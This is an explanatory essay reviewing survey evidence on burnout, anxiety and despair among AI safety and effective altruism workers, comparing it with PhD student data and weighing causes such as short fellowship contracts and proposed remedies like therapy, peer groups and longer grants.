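The most informative survey comes from Clearer Thinking, an organisation run by Spencer Greenberg, who described the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. The number of people who answered each question ranged from about 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. They worked on existential risk, but also on animal welfare and other causes popular in effective altruism, a movement that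 tries to find the ways of doing the most good.

Respondents picked the psychological challenges they faced in their work from a list. The median respondent picked six.

| Challenge | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
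| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Fifty-two per cent of respondents said such challenges did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder.

Burnout was about twice as common as hopelessness or depression (59% of respondents versus 29%). Even if everyone who reported hopelessness or depression was also burned out, just over half of the burned-out respondents would have reported neither, and the true share is probably higher. The survey counted hopelessness and depression together, and depression can have causes unrelated to AI or the fate of the world.

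This is good evidence against the idea that people in these fields burn out mainly because they have given up hope. But expecting doom could also exhaust people by making them work too hard. Therapists who treat people working on existential risk told Luisa Rodriguez, the podcast's host, that some patients live in a constant low-grade emergency and feel unable to slow down. A researcher who thinks there are three years left may find it hard to take a weekend off, and would report trouble switching off rather than despair. Testing this would require comparing survey responses from people with different P(doom) estimates, and Greenberg gave no such comparison.

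One respondent attributed the guilt to the world's effectively unlimited need, so "no amount of work registers as enough". An unclear success condition causes a similar problem, since in both cases people can't tell when to stop. But a charity worker who hands out mosquito nets can count every net and still face unlimited need. A clearer goal would help people judge their work, but wouldn't necessarily help them stop working at the end of the day.

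Some respondents also told 80,000 Hours and Greenberg's team that their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem. A couple complained that the questionnaire had no option for saying the work had improved their mental health, and one of them said working on the problem had largely resolved their hopelessness.

### Who answered, and who didn't

With 80 respondents, most of these figures have a sampling error of about ten percentage points either way. The gap between 68 and 29 per cent is much too large to be due to chance, but the gap between burnout and anxiety could easily be.

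Self-selection is a bigger worry than sampling error. Clearer Thinking posted an open, anonymous invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum, describing the survey as being about psychological challenges, and at least some respondents appear to have found it there. People who have had such challenges are more likely to click. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people who see an invitation are burned out. If 20 per cent of them answer, but only 6 per cent of the other 700 do, then 60 of the 102 respondents, or 59 per cent, will report burnout, although the true rate is 30 per cent.

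The invitation may also have missed the people most relevant to the argument about despair. It was open to those who had left the field, but someone who gave up alignment research two years ago may no longer read the forum, and someone who despaired before finding a job never worked in the field. A survey of people who are mostly still working will therefore undercount motivational paralysis.

A smaller survey included people who were still trying to enter the field. An organiser of AI safety work in Australia and New Zealand interviewed 35 people for about an hour each, listed the obstacles they mentioned, and then asked 37 people how much each obstacle had affected them. Seventeen of the 37 worked in AI safety and the other 20 hoped to. Of the 36 who answered a question about loneliness, 26 (72 per cent) said they had at least sometimes felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing such a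 career. About 83 per cent said they had at least sometimes felt negative emotions, which the question described as low confidence, self-doubt and fear of failure.

Those are the emotions of a job hunt, and the question didn't mention extinction. The obstacles people reported also fit a job hunt. On a scale from 0 to 5, a lack of well-paid local jobs had the highest average, at 3.11, followed by a lack of mentors at 3.03 and confusion about how much training they needed at 2.72. People on the technical side rated a lack of good feedback on their work at 2.50, compared with 1.23 among people in governance. This fits the complaint that technical alignment research gets too little feedback. However, the groups had only 21 and 13 members, and beginners may have meant that nobody senior had read their work.

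The organiser, who is not a trained social scientist, warned that there would be errors. Because more than half the sample was still outside the field, the results are better evidence of how hard it is to enter AI safety than of the strain of working in it.

A third survey has added almost nothing so far. In *Survey*, García (2024) invited AI developers, safety researchers, policy staff and worried members of the public to answer a questionnaire about the psychological effects of long-term engagement with AI, and promised to share the analysis. A page in García's portfolio, *AI Safety Ethics and Society*, shows an infographic of the results, but there seems to be no published write-up that gives the number of respondents or the rates of distress. One reader had warned that the answers would be hard to interpret because the questionnaire mixed people who think they are building the most useful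 technology in history with people who think it may soon kill everyone. Averaging their answers could give a result that describes neither group.

### The comparison with academia

In 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum presented the Clearer Thinking results as a sign of a serious problem in AI safety. Zsolt Kelly Bene replied that he doubted the work was unusually harmful, because early-career academics report similar difficulties. He thought that long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers could explain much of the distress, and that it was flattering to blame the importance of the work instead.

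| Difficulty | Clearer Thinking survey | Academic figure in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Impostor feelings | 60% | 42% had them frequently |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% or 17% had symptoms, depending on the study |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% or 24% had symptoms of depression |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely lonely |
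| Thoughts of leaving | 45% | 51%, because of work-related mental health concerns |

Kelly Bene said that GPT had found the academic figures, so they need checking against the original research. The loneliness figure is correct. Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues (2022), in *Doctoral researchers’ mental health and PhD training satisfaction*, found severe loneliness in almost 25 per cent of 222 doctoral researchers. But they ran the survey during a pandemic lockdown in Germany, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary academic life, a caveat the reply included. The reply was also right that 49 per cent of PhD students in a large 2019 survey described a long-hours culture at their university.

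The lower figures for anxiety and depression apparently come from a meta-analysis of PhD students by Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues (2021), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation*. Other studies report very different figures. In *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students*, 57 per cent of participants scored above the cutoff for moderate-to-severe depression and 34 per cent scored above the cutoff for anxiety. AI safety can therefore look better or worse than academia depending on which study is used for comparison.

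Impostor feelings are easier to compare, and they seem similar in the two groups. *The impostor phenomenon among doctoral students*, a review, cites one study in which 50.6 per cent of PhD students at Ghent University believed they had impostor feelings, and another in which 56 per cent of 130 psychology graduate students in Romania scored high for them.

Burnout figures from inside and outside academia are hard to compare because the surveys asked different questions. *Factors associated with the mental health of early‐career dementia researchers* cites a review in which 27 per cent of academic staff regularly experienced burnout. The higher figure from outside academia, 59 per cent on 80,000 Hours, counts people who had "some experience" of burnout, which could mean a single bad period.

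The same problem affects the rows on anxiety and depression. Greenberg's respondents ticked "anxiety or worry" on a list, while the academic studies mostly used questionnaires that screen for a disorder. His team apparently used such questionnaires too, and very few respondents seemed to have a disorder. If roughly one in five PhD students has clinically significant symptoms, people working on catastrophic risks and other large problems may be doing better than PhD students on the measure that is easiest to compare. Greenberg gave no exact figure and the cutoffs may differ, but this possibility is a reason not to conclude from the table that the two groups suffer equally.

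### Short contracts and repeated selection

Another participant in the discussion drew the opposite conclusion from the similar rates. Academia has low pay, too many PhDs for the available posts and little job security. AI safety is comparatively well funded, so if its workers are just as distressed, something else must be causing it, most likely the subject itself.

That argument holds only if AI safety jobs are secure, and Kelly Bene collected evidence that many aren't. By one estimate, self-described AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. Another estimate projected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026, many of them lasting between nine weeks and five months. Bene points out that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one counts workers and the other counts places over a year. If the average fellowship is full-time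 and lasts three months, 2,250 places amount to about 560 years of work, or roughly half of what those organisations' staff do in a year. Temporary work would then be a large part of the field, though not most of it.

Many fellows have to keep applying. Among 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, 21.5 per cent had done another at some point. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, recently accepted 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. About three-quarters of its fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months, and in 2024 they had to win an outside grant to do so. When MATS followed up one group of 18 people five months after that extension, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed.

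Eighteen people are too few to generalise from, and some independent researchers prefer to work alone. MATS also reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni stay in AI safety. Kelly Bene suspects that many of them stay by moving from one temporary position to the next, which the retention figure does not measure.

Research on academics makes it plausible that such conditions cause distress. *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers*, a meta-analysis, lists short contracts, job insecurity, competition, isolation and lack of feedback among the things early-career researchers blame for poor mental health. *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* found more depression and anxiety among those who worked longer hours, felt like impostors or were lonely. These are correlations, and some could run the other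 way, since a depressed student may need more hours to finish the same chapter.

None of this shows that short contracts explain the Clearer Thinking results, since many of those respondents may have had permanent jobs and many worked on something other than AI. One manager who has worked with many people in AI safety thinks burnout is high even among those who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop thinking about the problem. Friends and housemates can make it harder. On a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area, Greenberg was shocked that people couldn't have a single conversation that wasn't about AI, even at social events.

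A person can have all of these problems at once and may not be able to say which one keeps them awake. For example, someone might be on a four-month grant, live with three other alignment researchers and put P(doom) at 80 per cent.

### What it would take to blame backchaining

No published study seems to have made the comparison needed to show that working backward from catastrophe causes burnout or despair. Researchers would have to compare people who plan in different ways but are otherwise similar. They could ask each person how they chose their current project and whether they can say what would count as success. They would also record working hours, the time left on the person's contract and their P(doom), then measure burnout and hopelessness with standard questionnaires. If backward planners did worse than forward planners with the same hours, job security and P(doom), it would be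 reasonable to suspect that the planning method was the cause.

A study comparing burnout among backward and forward planners would have to be much larger than the existing surveys. If 59 per cent of backward planners and 44 per cent of forward planners were burned out, the study would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, before any adjustment for hours or contracts. The total, about 350 people, is nearly a third of the 2025 staff estimate.

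Researchers would also have to follow people over time. If they found more despair among people with vague goals, the despair could have come first, since an exhausted person may struggle to say what their work is for. Asking the same people again a year later would show whether the vague goals or the despair appeared first. Something else could still be causing both, but the follow-up would rule out some explanations.

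Comparing only planners with the same P(doom) could also hide part of the harm. Working backward from catastrophe every day may raise a planner's P(doom), and a higher P(doom) may lead to despair. The comparison would leave out any despair caused this way, so the researchers should report the difference both with and without adjusting for P(doom).

Clearer Thinking's existing data may allow an easier test. Its survey invited people in global health, who can often count deaths averted or cases treated, as well as people in AI safety, who mostly can't. If both groups reported the same amount of burnout and hopelessness, neither an unclear goal nor an expected catastrophe would be needed to explain the overall rates. If hopelessness was concentrated among the AI safety workers, that would be the first survey evidence for the critics of backchaining, but it would be weak because the two groups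 also differ in pay, age and much else. The survey had at most 110 respondents, so each group might be too small to tell.

### Therapy, peer groups and longer contracts

Respondents who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were the most likely to say that it was what helped them most. Many said they would advise newcomers to work at a sustainable pace, keep friends outside the field and act on the first signs of burnout. These are self-reports, and people usually seek help when they feel worst, so many would have improved somewhat without help and would still credit whatever they had tried.

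Behavioural activation, a treatment that suits motivational paralysis, has better evidence behind it, though from outside the field. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that it is among the most effective treatments for depression. Depressed people stop doing things they used to value, which makes them feel worse, so they do even less. The treatment has them list such activities and predict how much they will enjoy each one. They then do the activities and rate how much they enjoyed them, which is usually more than they predicted. They don't have to decide first whether anything matters. This suggests that a researcher who can't see the point of an experiment could run a small one before settling the argument about doom. Nobody seems to have tested this on alignment researchers, and it wouldn't show whether the experiment is worth running.

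Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit, runs free groups in which peers guide one another through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. It says earlier groups of ambitious altruists suggest a possible gain of 4 to 8 productive hours a week. That would be a large gain, 10 to 20 per cent of a 40-hour week. But Rethink Wellbeing made this estimate itself and mentions no comparison group. It planned to prioritise AI safety workers in its next round, in November 2026. If more people apply than it can take, it could choose among them by lottery and, three months later, compare those admitted with those turned away.

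The programme may struggle to fill its places, as its operations lead said the main problem was reaching people who could benefit. A directory for the effective altruism community listed 80 providers, but one coach with nearly five years of experience had received perhaps a dozen enquiries from effective altruists outside conferences and formally coached fewer than half of them. The 2026 forum post, however, reports that its writer looked for a therapist and found the existing lists not very helpful. There may be too few therapists who understand the work, or people may not ask for help until they are about to quit.

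Alignment researchers could get some support from meeting to discuss their work. A commenter from another safety-critical industry described regular meetings where people with the same job at different companies worked through shared technical problems. The meetings weren't meant as therapy, but the commenter felt less alone with a difficult safety problem after hearing that others were struggling with it too. Similar meetings could also give alignment researchers some of the criticism they miss when working alone.

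If insecure work causes much of the distress, a therapist can help a fellow cope with the next application but can't remove the cause. Kelly Bene argues that support for individuals costs more with every person who needs it, while changing how the field funds newcomers could help all of them at once. A funder could test this by randomly offering half of a group of similar applicants two-year grants and the rest the usual shorter ones. If burnout fell only among those with longer grants, job insecurity would be a large part of the problem, regardless of what the fellows believed about AI catastrophe.
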